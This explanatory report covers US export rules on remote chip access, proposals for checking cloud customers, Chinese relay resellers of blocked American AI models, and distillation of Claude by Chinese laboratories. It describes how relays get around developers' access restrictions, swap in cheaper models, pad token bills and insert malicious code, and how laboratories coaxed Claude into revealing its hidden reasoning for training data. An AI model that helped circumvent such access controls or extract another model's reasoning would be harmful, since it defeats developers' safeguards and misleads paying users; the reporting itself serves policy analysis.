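### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS announced its interim final rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The BIS press release says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for a Commerce agency to make about its own regulation. The rule covers ordinary AI chips, but it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the government's terminology.

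The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places them in the embargoed countries. Because the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, Alibaba can't avoid it by being registered in the Cayman Islands or by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

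"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). To get a chip's TPP, one takes the number of trillions of operations it can do per second and multiplies that by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

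990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with about 750 H100s before the rule applies, or fewer of a faster chip. If the servers in the Malaysian case each held eight H100s, as is common, the employer had rented 2,400, more than three times the limit.

The limit still leaves room to train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which impressed many people at the end of 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 750 chips would take a little over five months. A model like V3 is now well behind the frontier, and competing there takes far more computing power. But the rule may not be much of an obstacle for a smaller company that wants a decent specialised model.

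A laboratory could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several data centres. The rule partly prevents this by counting data centres as one if they are networked to share work as a single system. Training one large model across separate sites is hard because the chips constantly have to exchange results, but the laboratory could easily use those sites to run a finished model for customers.

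It's less clear how to count chips rented to several customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries in its summary, but to "an entity" in its explanation of the control. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one operator, the first wording suggests adding them together, while the second suggests counting each company separately, which would leave them all well below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and lists how to count them among the main issues for public comment.

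An operator that acquires the chips first and finds Chinese tenants later also needs a licence once it starts to provide this much computing power, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are in a foreign-made server. Many US export rules exempt foreign products in which American parts make up only a small share, but this one doesn't.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exception benefits ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It could be hard for data centres to apply, because the same chips can train both recommender systems and language models. An operator that relies on the exception will have to know what its tenant is running, which operators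 have usually avoided knowing. Where a licence is necessary, BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up with someone else. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian cloud company would have to wait for one. BIS says this exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence if it planned to rent a significant amount of that computing power to a Chinese company.

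The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they don't get one, they must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily inspect a data centre in Johor, but it can make it hard for the operator to get more chips. An operator that expects to buy new chips every few years therefore has a strong reason to comply, even if its Chinese tenant pays well.

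BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia and Singapore can't easily ignore this threat because they have built large data-centre industries.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

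Data-centre companies have a more technical complaint, about past rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster says the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether those rentals were lawful. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion might worry about its past contracts as well as its future ones. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

It's too early to know how well any of this works. The 90 days haven't run out, and a case-by-case licensing policy could be strict or generous. The rule should at least make it harder for a large Chinese laboratory to train openly in a Malaysian data centre with American chips. A laboratory that rents through a front company will be harder to stop, because the exporter needs a licence only if it knows who the customer is or has strong reason to suspect it.

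### Does the rule cover hosted models?

The November rule probably doesn't cover ordinary use of a hosted model, but its wording leaves some doubt. It applies to data centres that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company. When ByteDance sends a million prompts to an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's chips do some computing for ByteDance. BIS says it's concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

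A customer as large as ByteDance could easily exceed the limit if this counted. ByteDance is on track to spend at least $1 billion a year with Microsoft. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per H100, $1 billion is enough to rent about 38,000 H100s around the clock. Even if only a twentieth of that went on chips for hosted models, it would pay for 1,900 H100s, two and a half times the limit.

The rule is better read narrowly, as not covering customers who only send prompts to a model. These customers don't decide what the chips do and can't use them to train a model. BIS presents the rule as an extension of its limits on chip sales, and the press release describes the problem as "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". If BIS had meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of ChatGPT or Gemini, it would presumably have mentioned it. Wiley's view that the rule doesn't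 entirely overturn BIS's old position on cloud services also supports this reading.

The server's location also matters. BIS's summary of the rule is about overseas data centres, which wouldn't include a server in Virginia that answers ByteDance's prompts. The phrase "wherever located" in the more detailed explanation makes this slightly less certain. Even if the rule is read broadly, Microsoft might be able to avoid the problem by serving its Chinese customers from the United States.

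The hardest cases lie between renting chips and using a hosted model. Large customers can often reserve a fixed amount of a hosted model's capacity for their exclusive use, and some platforms let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. A Chinese company that reserved the equivalent of 2,000 H100s in Singapore for such training would look much more like a company renting chips. A cautious platform would ask BIS before signing that contract.

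### Should cloud providers check their customers?

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, find out who ultimately owned each account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

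BIS hadn't finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on training. The identity checks had a firmer basis because they rested on an order Trump himself had signed in January 2021, but they didn't become a general requirement.

The government has instead put similar checks into individual chip deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). When it authorised chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, for example, it announced that any licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) similarly requires screening of remote users of certain chips going to China. It also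 limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States, according to Pillsbury.

A general identity check would be most useful against front companies. If a new two-person company in Kuala Lumpur wanted to rent 3,000 chips, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to ask who was paying. It would also have given investigators a record to compare with other providers' records, which might show that the same owner was renting 700 chips from each of four providers.

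The proposal would have done much less about the cases from July 2026. It covered infrastructure on which customers run software they choose, so a company that only sent prompts to a hosted model would probably have fallen outside it. ByteDance's engineers subscribed to Anthropic as individuals, so an identity check would have found real people. When ByteDance buys OpenAI models, Microsoft already knows who the customer is.

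The cost of checking customers' identities would fall hardest on small providers. Suppose a hosting company with $2 million in annual revenue has 3,000 foreign customers, and checking each one takes an employee 20 minutes at $45 an hour. That comes to $45,000 a year, or more than 2 percent of revenue, before paying for lawyers or secure storage for the identity documents. A large platform can automate most of the work, and the expense would be tiny relative to its revenue. Some customers would also leave for foreign providers that don't check identities, and small companies can least afford to lose them.

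Most of that money would be spent checking people who rent a web server for a few dollars a month. A company with 500 H100s couldn't exceed the November rule's limit on its own, even if it rented every chip to a single Chinese laboratory. It would make more sense to require full ownership checks only for customers who rent a large number of advanced chips, and a simpler check for everyone else. Laboratories could still avoid the full checks by spreading their work over many small accounts, but this would slow their training.

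The Cloud Security Act, a bill that lawmakers proposed in 2026, would require cloud providers to report suspected misuse. These reports could show the government what a customer was doing, which an identity check does not. A provider might notice that a supposed video-streaming company was running thousands of chips at full capacity for weeks, as laboratories do when they train a model, or that dozens of accounts with different names were sending near-identical requests.

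But a cloud provider can report only what it sees. Part of its service is a promise not to look at customers' work, and many businesses would object if it began reading their data to meet a reporting duty. From the outside, training a language model can look similar to running a large scientific simulation. The lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as misuse. Ant's reported use of Claude broke a private contract but apparently no law, so a duty to report only illegal use wouldn't have covered it.

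Banks have had a similar duty for decades, and American banks file millions of reports on suspicious transactions each year. Many of these reports are defensive, because banks face penalties for failing to report a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer. Cloud providers would have the same incentive. They would probably file many reports on customers with Chinese names or Singapore addresses, most of them about people doing nothing wrong.

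A small provider could comply cheaply if it only had to report the misuse it noticed, but it would then have a good reason to notice as little as possible. If the law also required providers to look for misuse, small ones would need monitoring software and someone to review alerts at night and on weekends, which could easily cost more than the identity checks.

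## How do resellers supply blocked models, and what do buyers get?

A programmer in China who can't buy an American model from its developer or from Microsoft can usually get it from a relay, often for far less than the official price. Some relays are cheap because they pay little for their own access, and others because they deliver something worse than they advertise. Buyers have trouble telling which kind they are using, and either kind can read everything its users send.

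### Who sells and who buys?

The Information's October 2026 investigation, *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district, an area full of universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models.

Nobody has counted the sellers nationwide. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column on the investigation, gives an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relies on a South Korean newspaper's account of the same investigation, gives only the "tens of thousands" figure. These numbers appear to be guesses by people in the trade, who can't see most of their competitors and may want to make the business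 sound big.

Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of internet scans, and that the total later passed 80,000. There could be far fewer businesses than servers, because one seller can run many servers and some people probably run a relay only for their friends or colleagues.

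Team Cymru also looked at traffic to 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 per relay. That fits a market with many small sellers, although it doesn't give the number of customers, because an address can belong to one person, a whole office or another reseller. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so an AI developer couldn't cut off most relays by blocking one or two hosting companies.

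Some buyers are scholars and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to IANS. Others don't use AI enough to justify a subscription. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese report on the trade, puts the cheapest paid ChatGPT plan it covers at about 140 yuan ($20) a month, while a light user can often buy a million tokens from a relay for a few yuan. A relay also gives customers access to several developers' models through one account, including Chinese models that aren't blocked.

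The restrictions therefore explain only part of the demand for relays. If OpenAI and Anthropic began selling in China, many customers would presumably keep using relays because they cost less.

### Why can relays charge less than the developer?

In China, Claude tokens sell for as little as about a tenth of the official price, according to research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, as summarised by 안. Usage that costs $1 from Anthropic sells for around 1 yuan, or 14 cents.

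A relay typically spreads its customers' requests across a pool of accounts, sometimes hundreds of them. If Anthropic closes one, the relay moves the traffic to another, and some businesses specialise in supplying a replacement within 24 hours. Customers may not notice the closure because they don't have their own accounts with the developer.

Pooling also makes subscriptions much cheaper per token. Developers sell some subscriptions at a flat price because most subscribers use only a fraction of their allowance. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows $2,000 worth of usage at API prices. A relay could divide it among 20 customers and charge each $20. Each customer would get $100 worth of usage at an 80 percent discount, and the relay would take in $400 on a $200 subscription. The developer would lose money if providing all that usage cost more than $200.

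Tech星球 describes other sources of cheap supply. Some relays collect the free credit that developers give to new customers and start-ups. Some employees of large companies resell access that their employer gets very cheaply or without limits. Authorised distributors, which buy in bulk, can also sell to relays below the retail price.

IANS also reports that resellers get access through shell companies abroad, which sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud platform. These companies exploit much the same weakness as the overseas subsidiaries of large Chinese groups. The cheapest supply comes from accounts opened with stolen card details, because the cardholder or the developer ends up paying.

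Mo Li, a relay operator, told China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊) that relays whose costs are below a tenth of the official price basically rely on illicit supply (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). His own relay split accounts among several people, sometimes dozens in a day, which he considers legal. He has a commercial reason to cast doubt on cheaper rivals, but it's hard to see how anyone could honestly buy Claude for less than a tenth of what Anthropic charges.

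Qian doesn't think resale alone explains the lowest prices. She says a relay can also profit by quietly substituting a cheaper model or overstating the number of tokens used, and by selling customers' conversations as training data. A relay that makes enough from these practices can afford to sell access at a loss.

Different businesses run different parts of the supply chain, according to Qian. One company supplies accounts, another runs the relay, and smaller resellers buy access from the relay to sell on. Agents who bring in customers typically keep 20 to 40 percent of the sales, according to Tech星球. The page for the most common relay software reflects this specialisation, listing 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sell access to models through relays and two sell accounts. When Anthropic closes a batch of accounts, it hurts one relay for a while, but the customers and account suppliers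 remain available to the next relay.

Mo Li estimated that someone could open a relay for 2,000 to 5,000 yuan ($280 to $700). 中国新闻周刊 describes a factory worker who started one with AI's help and learned basic programming terms only afterwards. His customers were soon paying in from 1,000 to more than 10,000 yuan a day.

That was revenue, not profit, and the high earnings seem to have ended quickly. An AI trainer who knows the trade told Tech星球 that some people had made a million yuan a month, but mostly a few months earlier, and that much of it came from teaching others how to run relays. By June 2026 the market was crowded. Mo Li said that some competitors charged 3 percent of the official price and that nobody got customers without joining the price war. This competition gives sellers a strong reason to reduce quality, especially if customers can't easily tell.

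### China's action against relay operators

In 2026 Shanghai police detained at least one relay operator. 中国新闻周刊 reports that he announced his relay's closure in May, saying that police had held him for 37 days for obtaining access to models illegally. Chinese police can normally hold a suspect for no more than 37 days before prosecutors must approve a formal arrest. He was out on bail and expected a conviction. He had handed over his proceeds, would also have to pay a fine, and said he couldn't refund his customers.

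These details come from his own statement, and the magazine quotes no police account of the case. Tang Ke, a fellow operator, said others in the trade shut down relays they had run for months when they read the statement.

Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told the magazine that using reverse engineering to get around a foreign platform's technical protections might count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. If so, a relay operator in Shanghai could go to prison for defeating an American company's controls, though the company itself could only close the accounts. The argument wouldn't obviously apply to a relay that resells tokens from an authorised distributor.

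On 8 June, China's Ministry of State Security issued a warning about relays, which the state news agency published as *AI中转站”，风险要防范* (新华网, 2026). The ministry said that some relays keep customers' data and sell it to AI developers, pass off weak models as strong ones, or plant malicious code on customers' computers. It also objected that some send data abroad without the security assessment Chinese law requires.

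In the notice, the ministry credits relays with filling a gap in the market and lists getting around foreign providers' restrictions as one of their conveniences. It doesn't tell people to stop using relays. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry distinguished legitimate operators from unreliable ones and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. The Chinese government seems much more worried about fraud and data leaving the country than about whether Anthropic can enforce its sales policy.

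Tang's supplier had begun requiring its resellers to register as online service providers, which only companies with at least 1 million yuan in capital can do. Tang was preparing a new platform that would offer only officially authorised models, at higher prices. If more operators do the same, Claude will become harder to buy in China, because Anthropic doesn't authorise anyone to sell it there. But the trade The Information described in October was still large, so the detention and the warning can't have deterred many sellers for long.

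### Do buyers get the model they ordered?

Zhang and colleagues found the 17 relays in their March 2026 study through researchers who had used them. They started with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used a language model through an API. In 21 of these, the code sent requests to a relay. They then searched public code on GitHub for the same relay addresses, which led them to more papers and relays. They ended up with 187 papers, most by authors in places such as China where the official services are restricted.

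The study then audited three of the most popular relays between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. This gave 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one relay. The main identity test sends a set of questions to an endpoint and compares the style of the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their replies looked more like those of a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but not very closely.

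The test seems fairly reliable. When the researchers set up their own endpoints, some serving the advertised model and some a substitute, it was right 96 percent of the time. But a failure doesn't always mean that the customer got a worse model. In four of the 11 cases, the replies matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 where the customer had ordered GPT-5-mini. The test may have confused similar models, but in one case the relay was charging about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have afforded to send the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

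Most of the other failures look worse for the buyer. At two relays, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and one of those relays charged the full official price. However, the two endpoints scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on problems from a mathematics competition, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. Either the test misidentified the substitute, or the relays sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B.

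The study's most striking result came from a model that passed the identity test. Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The same model scored about 37 percent at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays used the real model but saved money by reducing or switching off its step-by-step reasoning. I doubt

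 that this is the whole explanation, because GPT-4, which had no separate reasoning mode, scored around 80 percent on MedQA in 2023. Relays that cut answers short or altered the questions could also have caused some of the drop.

It's also suspicious that three separate relays got almost the same bad score. The study couldn't establish why. All three may have bought Gemini from the same wholesaler, which would fit the layered market that Qian describes. In that case, the relays may not have known what they were selling.

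The study found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, but it tested only 24 endpoints at three relays and could easily have missed a real relationship.

These results are also a problem for people who never use a relay, because a paper about GPT-5 may describe some other model if its experiments used one of these endpoints.

### A larger test of newer models

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model they chose 25 questions that the official version usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each relay every question five times and compared its answers with those from the official API.

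The study flagged a relay if its accuracy on at least one model differed enough from the official version's. It flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time (p=0.07). The result is suggestive, but it misses the usual 5 percent threshold, and the researchers didn't pick the relays at random.

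The flagged relays fell short by very different amounts. One cheap relay got 41 percent of the Opus questions right, while the official API got all of them right. Another was flagged for a gap of less than 6 percentage points on Astra. Even the larger gap overstates the difference a customer would notice in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that cheaper models tend to fail.

A relay could save money by secretly using a cheaper model for some answers and still avoid being flagged. Wu and colleagues simulated such relays. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra, the test detected the swap only 4 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when Luna supplied half.

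The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 relay-model combinations. Five lost a flag and two gained one. Six relays had a flag in both rounds. At one relay that charged the official price, Astra had done well in the first round but now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, as if an older model were handling some of the requests. Several of the other changes were small enough to be chance. A buyer who tests a relay before buying a lot of credit therefore can't count on the same service two weeks later.

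The study also checked whether relays followed customers' limits on tool use. A model can send the customer's software requests for actions such as searching the web or running a command, and the customer can turn this off. Four relays returned such requests in the first round even though the researchers had forbidden them. They sent 30 in all, 24 of them from one relay, and none in the second round. The requests did no harm because the only tool available did nothing and the researchers didn't run it. But a programming assistant that carries out every request automatically could delete files or install software without its owner's consent.

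Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in the 3,332 responses they screened, but an earlier study of more than 400 relays did find some. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told 中国新闻周刊 that nine of those relays had inserted malicious code and that one had broken into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. The two results are compatible, since Wu and colleagues sent short, innocent requests that contained nothing worth stealing, and a dishonest relay might well tamper with responses only when there is something to steal.

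None of this evidence measures the Chinese market directly. Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States and included only relays with an English interface that accepted small payments by credit card or PayPal. Their cheaper group covers any relay that charges at least about 5 percent less than the official price, so it includes discounts far smaller than the 90 percent offered on Claude. The relays in the March study are closer to what Chinese researchers use, but it audited only three of them, in 2025. Sellers in China's price war could well be worse than those in either sample.

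### How extra tokens can cancel a discount

A relay can also overcharge without changing the model. Five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one short question, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416.

The extra tokens may be real, because some relays add long hidden instructions to each request that the model also has to process. Or the relay may be reporting a false number. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they could check the bills at six relays that let customers look up their balance automatically. All six charged exactly what their reported tokens and listed prices implied. Only one of them was among the five relays with large surpluses, and it did charge for the extra tokens.

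Suppose a request has n real input tokens, the relay adds x more, and it sells every token at a discount d. If the official price per token is p, the official bill is np and the relay's bill is (n + x)(1 − d)p. The two are equal when

x = nd / (1 − d)

A customer who uses 10,000 real tokens at a 60 percent discount pays more than they would have at the official price if the relay bills for more than 15,000 extra tokens (10,000 × 0.6 / 0.4). The table assumes an official price of $5 per million tokens, so the relay charges $2 per million.

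| 10,000 real input tokens | Tokens on the bill | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official API | 10,000 | 5.0 cents |
| Relay with no extra tokens | 10,000 | 2.0 cents |
| Relay with 4,200 extra | 14,200 | 2.8 cents |
| Relay with 15,000 extra | 25,000 | 5.0 cents |
| Relay with 60,000 extra | 70,000 | 14.0 cents |
| Relay with 60,000 extra, billed at a tenth of its normal price | 70,000 | 3.2 cents |

The last row matters because most of the surplus tokens in the study were cached. When a long prompt begins with text the model has already processed, developers reuse the stored work and usually charge much less for those tokens. If the relay passes that lower price on, the customer still saves more than a third, even with 60,000 extra tokens.

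On a short question of 36 tokens, only 54 extra tokens at the full relay price cancel out the same 60 percent discount. In the study's example, 4,224 of the 4,416 tokens were cached. Even if the relay charged a tenth of the full price for those, the input would cost nearly seven times as much as from the official API. That is only about an eighth of a cent per question, but it would add up for a customer whose software sends a million short questions a month.

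Padding matters less to customers of very cheap relays. At a 90 percent discount, a relay would have to bill for more than ten times the real number of tokens before the customer paid more than the official price. These bills also leave out the model's answers, which usually cost more per token than the input, so the discount on a long, accurately counted answer can make up for a padded prompt. For buyers who pay a tenth of the official price, getting a weaker model is probably a bigger worry than a padded bill.

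### Who can read a customer's requests?

Requests are encrypted on the way to the relay and again on the way to the developer, but the relay decrypts them in between, so its operator can read, change or save them. If the relay buys its access from another relay, the second operator can do the same, and the customer may not know that the second relay exists.

Programmers send resellers more than they might expect. A coding assistant often sends whole files along with a question, then resends much of the conversation at each further step. Those files can contain a company's unreleased product, its customers' records, or passwords that someone forgot to remove. Team Cymru saw 17 relays upload about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic and download only 1.4 gigabytes. It couldn't see the contents, but said the pattern could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary coding assistants would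 produce a similar imbalance.

Conversations like these are valuable to companies that want to train their own models. In May 2026 Qian had found no evidence that relays were selling them systematically. In September Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of relay users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor and used them for training. 안, who describes the report, discloses a business tie to MiniMax, another company Anthropic accuses in it. Anthropic also has an interest in making relays look dangerous. But Shao likewise told 中国新闻周刊 that people package complete conversations, especially about code, and sell them to model developers.

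The accuracy and billing tests can't detect this, because a relay can give perfect answers and still sell them all to someone else. Higher prices don't protect buyers either. Most relays in the March study had no identifiable owner, so a customer whose code turned up somewhere else would have trouble finding anyone to sue.

Even an honest relay operator can leak information between its customers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) studies what happens when many customers share a relay's account with OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose Alice sends a long confidential document through a relay, and Bob, another customer, later sends the same text. Both requests come from one account, so the developer may reuse its stored work on Alice's text and report to Bob that part of his prompt was cached, which tells him that someone else on the relay has sent that document.

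Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs for running relays. None separated customers by default, and under a shared account all five leaked this information with both developers. The attack is limited because Bob normally needs an exact copy of the beginning of the document, often more than 1,000 tokens. On one working service, the researchers recovered text they hadn't supplied in the probe, but only eight tokens of it and under carefully controlled conditions. For most customers, the operator is a much bigger risk than the other customers.

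The Ministry of State Security advises people to remove sensitive details before sending anything through a relay. This is easy enough for someone who wants help with an email, but harder for a programmer debugging her company's software, who usually has to send the code.

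## Can indirect users copy a model by collecting its answers?

A laboratory that already has a good model can improve it, sometimes by a lot, by training it on another model's answers, a method called distillation. It can't reconstruct Claude or GPT this way, because the answers don't contain the weights. But its own model keeps whatever it has learned, even if the laboratory then loses access. During 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distillation campaigns totaling more than 200 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. It attributed nearly three quarters of them to Alibaba.

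### From answers to a trained model

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. It chooses prompts, perhaps 100,000 real bugs from public software projects, preferably ones its own model gets wrong. It then sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers.

Answers are most useful for training a copy when they include the reasoning that led to them. A model trained only on corrected code learns little about how to find other bugs. American developers therefore hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several laboratories' efforts to get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

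Then the laboratory filters what it has collected. For bug fixes, it can remove duplicates, run each project's tests and discard the answers that fail. Essays and legal advice are harder to filter because no program can check them, so the laboratory may use a model to grade them. According to Anthropic, the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used Claude itself to score and clean its training data.

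Finally, the laboratory trains its own model, the "student", to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training tries to reduce

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next. A student that gave that token a 10 percent chance has a loss of about 2.3 on it, and one that gave it 90 percent has a loss of about 0.1. Each training step changes the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's choices more likely.

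A developer that distils its own model can use both the model's answers and the probabilities it gave to every other token it could have written. Someone who collects answers through an API usually sees only the final text, and so learns less from each answer.

The student also has to be a capable model already. DeepSeek trained the base of its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text before teaching it to answer questions, and no plausible number of saved answers could replace that training. The laboratory still needs its own data, chips and engineers to do it.

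The student model probably also needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and learns from a score. A student trained only on good solutions may not have learned to recover from its own mistakes, and it will make some in a programming job with fifty steps. The teacher can help by writing tasks or grading attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. But the student still has to make the attempts, which takes the laboratory's own computing power.

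### How much does a student improve?

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper introducing its R1 reasoning model compared two ways of training the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it solved 47 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek trained the other copy only on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and it solved 72.6 percent. R1 itself, which is about twenty times larger, solved 79.8 percent.

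Distillation closed most of the gap with the teacher, and did so with less computing power than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford got a large improvement from much less data the same winter. It trained another version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 selected questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after. It solved 11 when trained on 1,000 questions picked at random from the same collection, and 16 when trained on all 59,000. The test is small, but the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the quantity.

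These cases are favourable because a program can check answers in mathematics and Qwen had already learned a lot of the subject. The 1,000 examples probably trained it to make better use of what it had already learned. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley had much less success with weaker base models. After training on ChatGPT's answers, these models sounded like ChatGPT but closed little of the gap with it on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

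The Chinese laboratories reportedly wanted help with longer tasks, such as writing software using tools. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in these areas from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It also says that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. These experiments would be the most relevant to the question, but Anthropic's report gives no scores, model sizes or amounts of data, so readers can't tell how large the uplift was.

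### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The table gives Anthropic's own counts. They cover different periods, so they don't show which laboratory was most active per day. The two Alibaba rows partly overlap.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
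| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network |
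| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Anthropic, not OpenAI, gave the figure of about 25,000 accounts in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, according to a copy described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

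OpenAI suspended API users linked to Alibaba in the same month, also over suspected distillation, so the two companies are easy to mix up. OpenAI reported those users to the US government, according to The Next Web, but published reports of the suspension don't give the number of accounts or exchanges.

The 28.8 million exchanges came from 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of only about 26 per account per day. A programmer using a coding assistant can easily send more than that in a morning. At the campaign's peak, though, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is much harder to mistake for one person's work.

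The larger September figure also suggests that the June complaint didn't stop Alibaba. Even if every exchange in the letter took place after 1 May, the September total includes at least 122 million that weren't in the letter. Either most of the campaign came after 5 June, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba quickly moved to another pool of accounts when one was banned.

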